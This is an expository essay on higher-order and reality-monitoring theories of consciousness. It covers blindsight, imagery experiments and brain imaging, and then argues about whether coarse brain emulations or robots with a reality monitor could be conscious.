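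Brain scans and recordings from single cells indicate that the brain reuses its visual system to imagine things, so it needs some way to keep people from mistaking what they imagine for what they see. A separate system for imagination would avoid part of this problem, but Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) explain in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* why it would be wasteful. Someone who imagines turning a couch to see whether it will fit through a door relies on what their visual system has learned about how objects look from different angles. A separate system would need its own copy of all this knowledge. Copying only the current image would not be enough, just as a screenshot of a video game is not enough to continue playing it.

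These arguments make it likely that the brain sorts its signals somehow, but they don't show that a single mechanism does all the sorting, or that the sorting is what makes a state conscious. Phillips and Brown raise a related difficulty. Animals without a prefrontal cortex presumably have as much sensory noise as people do, yet they still act effectively. If these animals filter out noise by some other mechanism, Lau has to explain why that mechanism doesn't make their perceptions conscious, or accept that it does.

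### From a sensory signal to a belief

Suppose a person looks at a red dot and neurons in their visual cortex respond. The response may be too weak or too brief to reach the monitor. If it does reach the monitor, the monitor has to classify it from whatever cues are available. Some signals, such as those in the retinal cells that connect to the brain, have no direct pathway to the monitor.

The most important cue is probably the signal-to-noise ratio, which is how far the response exceeds the usual background activity. If a group of neurons normally fires 4 times a second, give or take 2, then 12 spikes a second is well outside the normal range and very likely reflects a signal. If the group normally fires 10 times a second, give or take 2, the same 12 spikes could easily be noise. The monitor therefore needs an estimate of the background. Michel thinks the monitor is more likely to rely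 on standing assumptions about noise than to track the noise exactly. The theory's explanations of blindsight and several illusions depend on those assumptions sometimes being wrong.

Voluntary control is another cue. An image that changes whenever the person wants it to is probably imaginary. But people also change what they see by moving their eyes, and some mental images are involuntary. Predictability can also help, because involuntary internal signals are usually less predictable than signals from the world. Dijkstra and colleagues add richness of detail. Someone who imagines tea-flavoured jelly to decide whether they would like it doesn't need to imagine the plate. According to *Imagery*, vividness cannot be decisive either, since people can vividly imagine objects that could not exist.

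No single cue always distinguishes perception from imagination, so Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that the brain must weigh several together. One textbook method for combining cues is to multiply their odds. Suppose that, before the brain considers any cues, a signal is equally likely to be real or imagined, that its strength favours reality by 6 to 1, and that its controllability favours imagination by 3 to 1. If the cues are independent, the combined odds are 2 to 1 in favour of reality. It is unknown whether the brain does something similar.

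If the theory is right, it should be possible to make the monitor reject a real stimulus, and Michel gives two examples. Researchers can attach a tiny projector to a contact lens so that its image moves with the eye and stays at the same place on the retina. Images of external objects rarely stay fixed like this, and the projected image usually fades from view. In motion-induced blindness, a bright yellow disc disappears while a grid of blue crosses rotates behind it, perhaps because a disc that stays put against a moving background resembles a blind spot. The theory predicts both effects, but they would also occur if the visual cortex discarded improbable signals by itself, without any higher-order representation.

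After classifying the signal, the monitor passes its output to the systems that form beliefs. Lau and Michel propose that this output contains a pointer. In a computer, a pointer is a symbol that refers to the place where a program stores information. If a program stores today's date at address 100, a pointer to address 100 refers to the date without containing it, and other parts of the program can use the pointer to read the date.

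Suppose the visual system holds its representation of the red dot at address 101. In Michel's account, the monitor's output would then mean either that the signal at 101 shows the world as it currently is or that the brain produced that signal itself. The output does not describe redness or dots. It is higher-order because it refers to a sensory state and indicates how reliable that state is. To build this monitor, an engineer would need a classifier and a system of addresses, but not the second, equally detailed set of representations that an inner sense requires.

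It is less clear what an address would be in a brain. In the visual cortex, similar stimuli activate overlapping groups of neurons, so a location could serve as an address. Phillips and Brown point out that olfactory areas have no such layout, and that the monitor might need a different kind of pointer for smells. Michel calls the evidence for pointers in the prefrontal cortex preliminary.

When the belief-forming system receives the message that 101 is reliable, it follows the pointer, finds the red dot and forms the belief that the person is now seeing one. Someone who learns that the dot is an illusion can decide that nothing is there, but will still be inclined to believe it is there. Michel uses this persistent inclination to explain why nobody can reason a headache away. If a fault prevents the visual signal from activating the monitor, there is no pointer and no such inclination, and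 the person sees the dot only unconsciously.

### The link to generative adversarial networks

Lau and Michel also call the monitor the "discriminator", a name they take from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two artificial neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into fake images. The discriminator receives a mixture of fake and real images and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training makes the discriminator better at detecting fakes and the generator better at producing fakes that the discriminator accepts. If half the images are real, the best possible discriminator gives an image x the score

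D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_fake(x)),

where p_real(x) and p_fake(x) are the probabilities of x among the real and the fake images. An image that is nine times as common among the real ones scores 0.9.

Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, proposed that the brain works in a similar way, and that a mechanism for telling reality from imagination is important for learning and inference. In Lau's version, the sensory systems correspond to the generator, because they can produce activity with nothing in front of the eyes, and the monitor corresponds to the discriminator. Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, also identify the discriminator with higher-order representations, which they describe as belief states about lower-level ones.

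The analogy with GANs is fairly loose. During training, a programmer labels which images are real for the discriminator. Nobody does this for a brain, so the monitor would have to learn from consequences, such as whether a hand reaching for an apple touches anything. Also, if a GAN's training succeeds completely, the fakes become perfect and the discriminator scores every image 0.5, which is no better than guessing. A person whose monitor reached that point could not tell a daydream from a perception.

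Phillips and Brown complain that Lau says little about how the monitor computes its output beyond this comparison. Cortese and Kawato (2024), in *The cognitive reality monitoring network and theories of consciousness*, find most theories of consciousness similarly vague and describe a more specific mechanism. In their model, the brain contains many pairs of networks. One network in each pair infers from a sensory signal what is in the world, and the other uses that inference to predict the signal. A small difference between the predicted and actual signals suggests that the pair is describing the world accurately, and a gating network in the prefrontal cortex then gives that pair more influence. The model also takes account of reward, because Cortese and Kawato developed it mainly to explain how animals learn quickly from few examples. The model shows that engineers could build some kind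 of reality monitor, but it doesn't show that Lau's monitor works this way.

### Blindsight as a misplaced criterion

People with blindsight guess well about things they report not seeing. Lau thinks they report not seeing them because the monitor's criterion stays the same when the signals change. After damage to the primary visual cortex, both the noise in the visual system and its responses to stimuli get weaker. If the criterion is still set for the old level of noise, the monitor will classify genuine responses as too weak to be reliable.

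In the earlier example, noise has a mean of 0 and responses to a stimulus have a mean of 2, both with a spread of 1, and the criterion is 1. If damage shrinks all activity to a quarter, the responses to a stimulus have a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.25. If the criterion stays at 1, it is two spreads above that mean, so the monitor accepts only about 2 per cent of stimuli. It accepts noise about three times in 100,000. The person would almost always say that nothing was there.

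But the signals are as informative as before, because sensitivity, d′, is 0.5 divided by 0.25, which is still 2. Suppose an experimenter shows a stimulus in one of two intervals and asks which one. The person can pick the interval with the stronger response, and dividing both responses by four doesn't change which is stronger. The probability of a correct choice is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations above its mean. This is 92 per cent both before and after the damage.

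| | Before damage | After damage, old criterion | After damage, new criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and spread of noise | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.25 | 0 and 0.25 |
| Mean and spread of responses to a stimulus | 2 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.25 |
| Criterion | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Stimuli accepted | 84% | 2% | 84% |
| Noise accepted | 16% | 0.003% | 16% |
| d′ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct choices between two intervals | 92% | 92% | 92% |

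The example is idealised, because real patients usually lose some sensitivity as well. The last column shows the prediction that conscious vision should return if the monitor learned the new level of noise, even if the damaged cortex had not recovered. Lau's account therefore requires the monitor to keep failing to learn, and the reason it would do so is not obvious.

The same figures also fit Ian Phillips's rival explanation, that blindsight is degraded conscious vision and patients deny seeing anything because they are cautious about saying "yes" to such faint experiences. Phillips attributes the misplaced criterion to the patient's decision about what to report, while Lau attributes it to an automatic mechanism that determines whether there is any experience to report. In *Blindsight and visual awareness*, Azzopardi and Cowey found that a patient's criterion differed between "was anything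 there?" questions and forced choices. This supports the idea that the criterion matters, but does not settle whether it belongs to the patient's decision or to an automatic mechanism.

In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau grant that Phillips has alternative explanations for some studies, but they still defend unconscious vision. Some of their evidence comes from GY, a blindsight patient who bet on his own answers. His bets tracked his accuracy less well in the blind part of his visual field than elsewhere. Lau takes this as a sign that GY had no awareness to guide the bets. Phillips and Brown reply that very weak awareness or a bias in betting could produce the same result.

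### Peripheral vision and injected noise

The monitor can also make the opposite mistake and assume too little noise. In the earlier example, doubling the spread without moving the criterion nearly doubled the false alarms. Something similar may happen in peripheral vision. According to Michel, people in several studies more often reported stimuli that were not there when judging the edges of the visual field, and were overconfident in their answers. He calls this subjective inflation. A monitor would produce it if it applied the noise level of central vision to the noisier periphery, and might also produce it if it was wrong about the shape of the noise distribution.

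Phillips and Brown find two readings of inflation in Lau's book. On the first, peripheral vision is poor and people misjudge it to be rich. On the second, the monitor tags weak and noisy signals as genuine perception, so people really do have a rich experience, though much of it is inaccurate. The second reading is closer to Lau's theory, but false alarms and high confidence are equally compatible with the first.

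If excess noise explains inflation, adding noise to the visual cortex should make people less accurate and more confident. Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues tested this in *Direct injection of noise to the visual cortex decreases accuracy* (2011) using transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head induces a brief current in the brain. Participants saw a small bar tilted left or right for 33 milliseconds, then pressed one of four buttons to report both its tilt and whether their confidence was high or low. The researchers delivered a pulse 100 milliseconds after the bar appeared. They aimed it at the visual cortex in half the blocks and at the top of the head in the other half, where they expected no effect on vision.

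The pulses had to be too weak for participants to notice any change in what they saw. The researchers found the intensity at which each person began to see phosphenes, flashes caused by the stimulation, and set the pulses to 80 per cent of it. Pulses to the visual cortex made people less accurate but more confident. The researchers compared five models, and the best was one in which the pulses increased the spread of the visual signal without changing its average strength.

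Some made-up numbers show how this is possible. Suppose that left and right tilts produce signals with means of −1 and 1, that the spread is 1, and that people report high confidence when a signal is below −2 or above 2. They are right on 84 per cent of trials and highly confident on 16 per cent. If the spread rises to 1.5, accuracy falls to 75 per cent, but people are highly confident on about 28 per cent of trials. Their confidence rises because extreme signals are more common and their confidence criteria have not moved to compensate.

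Eleven people took part in the experiment, but four never saw phosphenes and one performed at chance, which left only six for the analysis. *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence* points out that the researchers inferred the extra noise from behaviour and did not record it in the brain. An artificial neural network in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* gave the same pattern when its designers added noise to its first layer, so the proposed mechanism is at least workable. Rahnev, in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, reviews many other manipulations that separate confidence from accuracy.

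Similar effects occur without stimulation. The excitability of visual neurons varies from moment to moment, and Michel reports that when it is high just before a stimulus, people give higher ratings of visibility and confidence but are no more accurate. They also more often report stimuli that were not there. All these findings are consistent with a monitor that has a fixed criterion. But the findings are about what people report, and someone who is more confident about seeing a bar does not necessarily experience it more vividly.

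### Mistaking imagination for perception

In a classic 1910 experiment, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. All of them mistook the pictures for their own imagination. This may be because the brain discounts any signal that matches what a person intends to imagine.

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested this idea on a much larger scale. Online participants looked at flickering noise and imagined a striped pattern tilted left or right. They did this ten times, each time rating the vividness of the image from 1 to 5. During the tenth attempt, a real pattern gradually appeared until it was barely visible, tilted either the same way as the imagined one or perpendicular to it. The researchers then asked whether there had been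 a pattern on the screen. Each person had only one such trial, because people who have been asked this question will start looking for real patterns.

The researchers recruited 400 people and excluded 128, mostly because they could not tell the patterns apart well enough in a later test. When the real pattern matched the imagined one, 41 per cent of participants judged it real, compared with 25 per cent when it did not. If the brain discounted whatever a person intended to imagine, a match should have made people less likely to judge the pattern real. Among participants with a matching pattern, those who judged it real rated their imagery as more vivid (3.12 on average) than those who thought they had imagined it (2.16).

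Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment, with 339 participants and no real pattern, because some people in the first might have rated the vividness of the real pattern instead of their imagery. Participants who wrongly reported a pattern still rated their imagery as more vivid than those who did not (2.80 against 2.29).

In the model that fits these results, the brain adds the two signals together:

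S = V + αX,

where V is the strength of the imagery, X is the signal from the eyes and α sets how much weight that signal gets. People judge the pattern real if S exceeds a reality threshold, which Dijkstra and Fleming set at 2.5 in their simulations. Suppose that α is 1, the imagery has a strength of 2 and a faint real pattern adds 1. If the two match, the total is 3 and the pattern seems real. If they have different tilts, the signals don't add up, and neither crosses the threshold. On this model people rarely confuse the two in daily life only because imagery is usually weak. Perky's result could be a false positive, or her participants may have had a higher threshold, since in 1910 nobody expected pictures to appear on a wall.

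*Mistaking imagination for reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues, 2021) had earlier found, in three experiments, that imagining a pattern made people more willing to report seeing it, whether or not they expected it. Confidence does little to guard against mistaking an imagined pattern for a real one. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming) found that people's criteria for high confidence shifted along with their criterion for reporting a pattern.

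This research supports a threshold for judging a signal real, but that may not be the threshold for consciousness. Participants who decided that they had only imagined the pattern still rated the vividness of their image at 2.16, so the image was presumably conscious. Lau's theory therefore needs at least three outcomes, so that a signal can be perceived, consciously imagined or not experienced. Lau does suggest that the monitor tags perception, memory and imagination differently. Phillips and Brown ask whether a single decision could produce all of these, or whether the brain makes several similar decisions in different places.

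### Brain areas involved in reality monitoring

Dijkstra and Fleming looked for a common measure of strength in the brain by reanalysing scans of 35 people who had seen pictures very briefly or imagined them, and had rated how visible or vivid each was. In both tasks, activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the pre-supplementary motor area and the anterior insula varied with the ratings. A classifier trained to distinguish high from low ratings in one task could also do so in the other, which suggests that the brain uses a similar code for both. But the classifier was right only 52 to 53 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

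In a later experiment by Dijkstra's group, published in 2025, participants did the task in a scanner. Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain may help it distinguish imagination* reports that 26 people took part. They imagined diagonal stripes while watching a screen of static and said whether real stripes were there, as they were half the time. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* reports that activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain, predicted whether people thought the stripes were real, even when they had only imagined them. The researchers call this activity a "reality signal" and think the anterior insula compares it with a threshold to produce a yes-or-no decision.

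*Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025) describes the result as a signal in the fusiform gyrus that higher brain regions monitor. This matches the general design of Lau's theory. It gives weaker support for his placing the monitor in the prefrontal cortex, because the fusiform gyrus is a visual area and the insula is not normally counted as prefrontal. The scans also show only a correlation. Dijkstra told Scientific American that her group plans to test whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus makes things seem more or less real, which is technically very difficult.

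Most of the evidence for a prefrontal location comes from memory studies, which test whether people can remember if they saw something or only imagined it. In *Brain mechanisms of reality monitoring*, Simons, Garrison and Johnson review experiments in which people either read phrases such as "bacon and eggs" or completed "bacon and ?". When they later tried to recall which they had done, activity changed in the medial anterior prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain. A fold in this region, the paracingulate sulcus, is prominent in only about half of people. Healthy adults who lack it on both sides are less accurate at remembering what was real.

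Studies of schizophrenia provide further evidence. Simons and colleagues surveyed 20 studies with 700 patients and 505 controls, and 19 found that patients were worse at reality monitoring. All five studies that compared patients with and without hallucinations found that those who hallucinated were more likely to remember their own thoughts as real events. The length of the paracingulate sulcus also differs between patients who hallucinate and those who don't. However, two studies of healthy people prone to hallucinations found no such impairment, so poor reality monitoring may be only one cause of hallucinations. Deciding whether a memory is real also takes reflection that ordinary seeing doesn't, so the two don't necessarily depend on the same brain region.

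There is less evidence about present perception. Michel cites studies that recorded from the lateral prefrontal cortex and found that its activity differed depending on whether an animal was seeing something or holding it in memory. In one of these studies, the visual cortex represented seen and remembered contents in much the same way, so the difference appeared later in processing, where Lau would expect it.

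None of these studies can distinguish Lau's monitor from Fleming's awareness state, because a brain area that responds to vividness would fit both. Lau's theory requires a signal specific to reality, whereas on Fleming's account vividness is the main cue. Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026), in *How does your brain know what's real?*, have begun to separate the two by searching two public sets of scans for areas where activity differed between perceiving and imagining, regardless of the object. They found candidates in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and in two areas outside the prefrontal cortex, the dorsal parietal cortex and the left ventral occipital cortex, which is visual. They have not yet tested whether these areas carry a reality signal that is independent of vividness.

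### Lau and Michel's robot

If the theory is right, engineers might be able to build a conscious machine without copying a brain. Lau and Michel imagine a robot with colour sensors, a reality monitor and a general system for forming rational beliefs. Its noisy sensors sometimes respond when there is no colour to detect. If the monitor classifies a false red signal as reliable, the robot becomes strongly disposed to believe that something red is there. It might report that it knows nothing red is there but "still [has] the urge to believe" that there is. If engineers prevent the monitor from detecting certain signals, the robot forms no perceptual beliefs from them, much like a person with blindsight.

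The robot also has something like a point of view. If its red and blue sensors give nearly identical signals, so that the monitor's pointers lead to the same address for both, the robot will report that red and blue surfaces look the same to it, even after being told that they differ. Michel combines the monitor with quality space theory, which defines how a colour looks by how easily the system can tell it from others. A robot that compares colours this way relies on how its own sensors respond, not on the physical properties of the surfaces.

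The obvious objection is that this robot seems to feel nothing. A complete description of its sensors, pointers and stubborn beliefs does not seem to require an experience of red. Phillips and Brown remark that "zombie" systems with a reality monitor and no experience are easy enough to imagine. Lau accepts that some people will find the robot unconvincing. He asks what would be a more plausible candidate for consciousness, and mentions an inactive set of logic gates, brain tissue in a dish and a simple network that broadcasts information globally.

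That reply is weaker than it looks, because the robot could be the best candidate on Lau's list and still have no experiences. The list also leaves out theories that tie consciousness to biology, such as those on which consciousness began with circuits that combine sensory information with the needs of a living body. Lau's view also faces a version of his own objection to global theories. He objects to them partly because they imply that very simple programs and robots may be conscious, but he accepts that a relatively simple robot with the right monitor could be, while doubting that many animals are. He can say that the monitor makes the difference, but anyone who finds it absurd that a simple broadcasting robot could be conscious may not see why adding a classifier and some pointers should change their mind.

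## The argument that neuron-level detail does not matter

Lau and Michel's robot has no neurons, yet on their theory it might see red. If that is right, copying a person's brain cell by cell seems an extravagant way to obtain conscious sight. Most higher-order theories appear to support the same conclusion, by a short argument:

1. A mental state is conscious because the system suitably metarepresents it.
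2. Metarepresenting is a functional relation, which depends on what states cause and how the system uses them.
3. Mechanisms coarser than neurons, or quite different from neurons, can realise that relation.
4. So a match with the brain at the level of neurons is not part of what consciousness consists in.

The conclusion does not imply that any particular coarse copy would be conscious, or that anyone knows how to build one. It also leaves open how detailed the copy's first-order states must be for red to look the way it does.

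### A functional theory of consciousness

In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) states the core of the argument, although he is sceptical about whole brain emulation. He thinks that whether a copy of someone's wiring diagram would reproduce their mind depends on which theory of consciousness is true. Higher-order thought theory is favourable to emulation because its central relation, a thought monitoring another mental state, is functional. Monitoring, he writes, "does not involve implementation or machinery at all", so many different mechanisms should be able to do it.

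In a footnote, Mandelbaum allows that someone could accept higher-order theory and reject functionalism, but they would have to explain both monitoring and the content of thoughts in non-functional terms. He can't think of any higher-order theorist who does this. Richard Brown comes close, because he leaves open whether higher-order representations depend on some biological feature of the brain. The footnote is good evidence of what higher-order theorists tend to believe, but the transitivity principle does not itself commit anyone to functionalism.

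Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) classify the theory the same way in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. They sort theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as decisive. The coarsest level covers only behaviour, and the next covers the algorithm that produces it. Finer levels add the causal relations among physical parts, then the self-maintenance of a living organism, and finally the organism's interaction with its surroundings. Chandaria and colleagues place higher-order thought theory at the algorithmic level and call it "fully computational functionalist".

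In symbols, let x be a complete physical description of a system and c(x) a description of its computations alone. A computational theory says that the system's experience, E, depends on x only through c(x):

E(x) = h(c(x)).

If a brain and a computer have the same c(x), they have the same experiences, whatever they are made of.

The claim that consciousness depends on computation does not settle how finely to describe the computation. A program that tracks every ion current in a brain also performs a computation, and c(x) might have to include all those currents. Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge a version of this difficulty, which Henry Shevlin calls the specificity problem. The case for a coarse description has to come from what particular theories require. Rosenthal's theory requires a thought that one is seeing red, and Lau's requires a pointer and a verdict about reliability. Neither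 requirement seems to depend on particular ion currents.

Computational functionalism also rests on three claims that Chandaria and colleagues consider open to dispute. The claims are that a computer can, in principle, calculate the relevant activity of the brain, that real hardware can do so in a practical amount of time, and that the calculation preserves whatever organisation mental states depend on. The Church–Turing thesis does not by itself establish the first claim, though people sometimes try to derive it from the thesis. The thesis is that a simple idealised computer can compute anything that a systematic mathematical procedure can, and whether the brain's activity amounts to such a procedure is an empirical question.

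### From human brains to other systems

The evidence that metarepresentation makes states conscious comes from people. Blindsight, for example, lets researchers compare conscious with unconscious perception, but both occur in brains made of living neurons. *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad, 2024) explains why such comparisons reveal little about machines. Even if a neural state accompanied consciousness perfectly in humans, a functional state might always accompany it too, and the functional state might be what matters. Conversely, a perfect correlation between consciousness and metarepresentation in humans would not show that metarepresentation is enough in a system without neurons.

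Saad points out that functional theories have "hybrid" versions, which require both a functional role and a biological mechanism to fill it. On a hybrid higher-order theory, a state is conscious when living neurons metarepresent it. This theory would fit every experiment on human beings as well as the purely functional one does. The purely functional theory is simpler, and if metarepresentation explains why the driver is unaware of seeing the bend, adding "by living neurons" explains nothing more about the driver. That is a reason to prefer the functional version, though not a very strong one. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, adopt functionalism only as a working hypothesis. They think anyone who extends a theory beyond humans must first justify which features of human organisation should stay the same in other systems.

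Ned Block rejects the link between consciousness and metarepresentation even in humans. One of his arguments, which Mandelbaum summarises, uses an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. People saw three rows of four letters for a fraction of a second. Without a cue, they could name only three or four of the twelve letters. If a cue after the display told them which row to report, they could name three or four letters from that row, whichever it was. Block infers that people consciously see all twelve letters but can access only a few, so experience "overflows" access. If he is right, functional theories wrongly treat some letters as not consciously seen because they never acquire the required role.

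A higher-order theorist can reply that the experience is less specific than Block assumes. People may represent themselves as seeing a grid of letters without representing each letter's identity, much as they see a distant grove as trees. Rosenthal's theory also doesn't define consciousness as availability for report, so the argument applies less strongly to it than to global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to broadcasting information across the brain. Even if all twelve identities are conscious, it does not follow that consciousness is biological. Recurrent processing theory places consciousness in feedback loops between sensory areas, which could hold more letters than a person can report, and Chandaria and colleagues classify that theory as computational too. Overflow therefore threatens the first premise, but not functionalism in general.

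### What a copied state represents

If metarepresentation makes states conscious, a copy of a metarepresentation must still represent what the original did. Philosophers disagree about what gives a state its content. Saad mentions historical theories, on which a state represents a property because evolution or learning selected the state for varying with that property. On these theories, a state's present causes and effects do not determine what it represents.

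Donald Davidson's "swampman" is the standard test case. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a molecule-for-molecule double of Davidson. The double talks like him and answers questions about his childhood, but its brain states have no history of selection. On a strictly historical theory of content, those states have no content when the double first appears. The double therefore has no metarepresentations, although it works exactly as Davidson does. If the historical theory is right, metarepresenting is not purely functional, and the second premise is false as it stands.

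Most people find this verdict on swampman hard to believe. In any case, an emulation differs from swampman because engineers would set its states to match those of a particular brain, so what the person learned would cause the copy to be as it is. On Ruth Millikan's historical theory, an item can inherit a function by being copied from earlier items that performed it, so a copied visual system and reality monitor could plausibly inherit their functions.

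This defence gets weaker as the copy gets coarser. If engineers replace the monitor with a classifier of their own design, the classifier is not a copy of anything. Its content might come from their intentions, as a fuel gauge's does, or from its training. A theorist who thinks that designers' intentions provide only second-hand content will say it must come from the training. On historical theories, a coarse module can therefore differ in content from a neuron-level copy even when both work equally well. But this difference comes from the module's origin, and adding neuron-level detail would not remove it.

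Chandaria and colleagues list developmental history as one indicator of consciousness, but only for theories that locate consciousness in an organism's interaction with its environment. Those theories give reason to doubt that a system created fully formed would be conscious. Among higher-order theories, the one proposed by Cleeremans and colleagues comes closest to raising this doubt, because it requires learning. But a copy of an adult would inherit what the original had learned.

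Other theories explain content by present use, so that a state represents red if red things normally cause it and the system uses it to deal with red things. These theories suit emulation better, but they make content depend on connections outside the higher-order part of the copy. If a technician accidentally swapped the camera's red and green channels, the copy would at first mistake green things for red. After it had used the swapped signals successfully for years, its old "red" state might come to represent green. The content of the thought "I am seeing red" would then have changed too, even if the prefrontal part of the copy had not.

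On Lau's pointer account, a copy can lose content in another way. In Michel's example, the monitor's output refers to whatever the visual system holds at address 101. If engineers reorganise the visual model and put something else at that address, the output will be about the wrong state. They would have to keep the monitor and the visual model consistent with each other, but they could still model both coarsely.

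On most use-based theories of content, a copy with no senses and no body would have trouble having mental content. Mandelbaum thinks this is a minor obstacle, because anyone who could copy a brain could also give the copy inputs, outputs and some objects to interact with. So the second premise still holds if content depends on use, as long as the functional relation includes the system's connections with the world.

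### Neuromodulators and subneural detail

Mandelbaum's main doubt about emulation concerns neuromodulators, such as serotonin and dopamine, which change how neurons respond to their inputs. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, every neuron and synapse is subject to them. They can make a neuron that fires steadily fire in bursts instead, and they can switch a whole circuit on or off. Drugs that act on this chemistry can quickly make a person sleepy or cause hallucinations, probably without altering the wiring. Mandelbaum finds it implausible that neuromodulators could change the basic function of every neuron without affecting any cognitive property.

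He concludes that functionalists may have to become "subneural functionalists", who hold that the mind depends on functional properties below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below. That would make emulation less appealing in practice. Engineers hoped to copy a brain without understanding it, but the finer the relevant detail, the more they have to measure and store. If they had to duplicate a brain molecule by molecule, the project would be hopeless for a very long time.

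The argument works well against a bare wiring diagram, but few people who have studied the engineering think a wiring diagram is enough. Most of the participants in the 2007 workshop expected to need levels 4 to 6 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, and level 6 includes the concentrations of neurotransmitters. The argument also doesn't show that the molecules matter apart from what they do. Suppose dopamine doubles a neuron's response to its inputs. A model can double the response without simulating any dopamine molecules. A single variable would be enough for a whole area if every neuron in it responds in the same way, but the model needs far more detail if each synapse responds differently. This is the problem of scale separation again, and researchers will have to settle it by measurement.

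### Block, Seth and the living brain

Block's own theory of consciousness is biological. As Mandelbaum describes it, experience arises from the exchange of information between electrical and chemical formats in the brain, and the particular hardware is essential. Besides overflow, Block appeals to the explanatory gap, our inability to understand how a subjective experience could be identical to an objective brain state. He thinks functional theories cannot explain why this gap exists. Mandelbaum replies that the biological theory seems to have the same problem. He seems right, because it is no easier to understand how an exchange between electrical and chemical signals could be the experience of red.

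Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, connects experience with the regulation of a living body. According to Chandaria and colleagues, Seth and Manos Tsakiris trace consciousness to the organism's continuing effort to keep itself alive, and Seth challenges computational functionalism directly in his recent papers. An emulation could include a simulated body with simulated blood sugar to regulate. It is much harder to say whether anything would be at stake for the emulation, since a fall in the number representing blood sugar would endanger it only because a programmer made it do so.

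John Searle made a related point when he noted that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet, and asked why a simulation of a brain should make anything conscious. Functionalists reply that simulating some processes is enough to carry them out. A simulated calculator really does add, because adding consists in getting from the right inputs to the right outputs by the right steps. If metarepresenting is like adding, a simulated brain really metarepresents. The comparison with adding is more natural for higher-order theories than for Seth's view, because they explain consciousness in terms of representation. But a critic can still say that a simulated brain would represent experiences without having them, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.

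The biological objections apply to detailed emulations as much as to coarse ones. Block would not accept an emulation that tracked every molecule, because it would still contain no living cells. Integrated information theory isn't a biological theory, but it has a similar consequence because it identifies consciousness with the causal structure of the physical hardware. In an example from Chandaria and colleagues, a network of four units scores 391.25 on the theory's measure, while a computer of 117 units that produces exactly the same outputs scores less than 6. If any of these critics is right, adding neurons to a program on an ordinary computer will not help make it conscious. Only subneural functionalism gives engineers a reason to copy the brain in finer detail.

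Chandaria and colleagues, including Seth, treat biological requirements as restrictions on how a function may be realised, so several kinds of theory can add one, as in Saad's hybrid views. Someone can accept everything higher-order theorists say about the function and still insist on the restriction. Settling the dispute therefore requires an argument about the material itself.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

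David Chalmers offered such an argument in the 1990s. In his thought experiment, a surgeon replaces one neuron in a person's brain with a chip that responds to every input just as the neuron did. The chip must also respond to neuromodulators and release them where the neuron would have. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the person behaves as before and still says that a red dot looks bright red. The surgeon then replaces another neuron, and continues until no neurons are left.

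If living neurons are essential, the person has no experience at the end, so their experience either vanished all at once or faded. The first is hard to believe, because replacing a single neuron among 86 billion would have ended the experience. If it faded, then at some stage the dot looked dull pink to the person, who was still attentive and reasoning normally but sincerely judged it to be bright red. Chalmers finds it implausible that somebody with no fault in their functioning could be so badly wrong about their own experience. He concludes that the experience most likely remains throughout.

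In a second version, the person keeps the original visual circuit and also has a silicon duplicate, with a switch between them. If the two circuits produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would make the dot alternate between looking red and looking blue. But the person would never notice, because flipping the switch would change nothing that affects their judgements.

A defender of biology can answer that the judgements prove very little, because Chalmers has set up the case so that they cannot change, whatever happens to the experience. People can also be drastically wrong about what they experience. Some patients who lose their sight to brain damage insist that they can still see. Chalmers would say that these patients, unlike the person with the chips, have a fault in their functioning. His argument is persuasive to anyone who thinks that a person with a healthy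 mind cannot be completely wrong about their own experience, but biological theorists can deny this. Brown's non-relational reading would rule out a mismatch between experience and judgement if the chips realise the same higher-order representations, but he leaves open whether chips can do that.

The argument also supports a weaker claim than the third premise. Each chip reproduces everything a neuron does to its neighbours, so the case shows at most that a mechanism can be different from neurons, not that it can be coarser. To show that it can be coarser, the surgeon would have to replace larger pieces. One chip might replace a hundred neurons and send the same signals to the surrounding neurons, and later a single module might replace the whole visual cortex. The person's reports would stay the same at each stage.

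But this can go too far. If one module replaces the entire brain, the only signals left to match are the inputs from the senses and the outputs to the muscles. An enormous table listing a response to every possible history of inputs would match them, as Block pointed out in the 1980s, but hardly anyone thinks such a table would have a mind.

Higher-order theories suggest how far an emulation can be simplified. On relational readings, the emulation needs a first-order state and something that represents it. A module can replace even a large amount of machinery on either side of that relation if it still produces the state or the representation. A module that takes in light and outputs the words "I see a red dot" may contain neither. Engineers may therefore be able to leave out the neurons, but they cannot replace vision and its monitor with one module that matches only their inputs and outputs,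 and assume that the module preserves the relation between them.

### What engineers may have to copy anyway

Engineers may have to copy neurons to produce the right metarepresentations, even if neurons are not part of consciousness itself. We can test whether a requirement is constitutive or only instrumental by supposing that engineers could produce the same metarepresentations another way, and asking whether the detail would still matter. A functionalist would say that ion channels no longer matter in that case, while Block would say that living cells still do.

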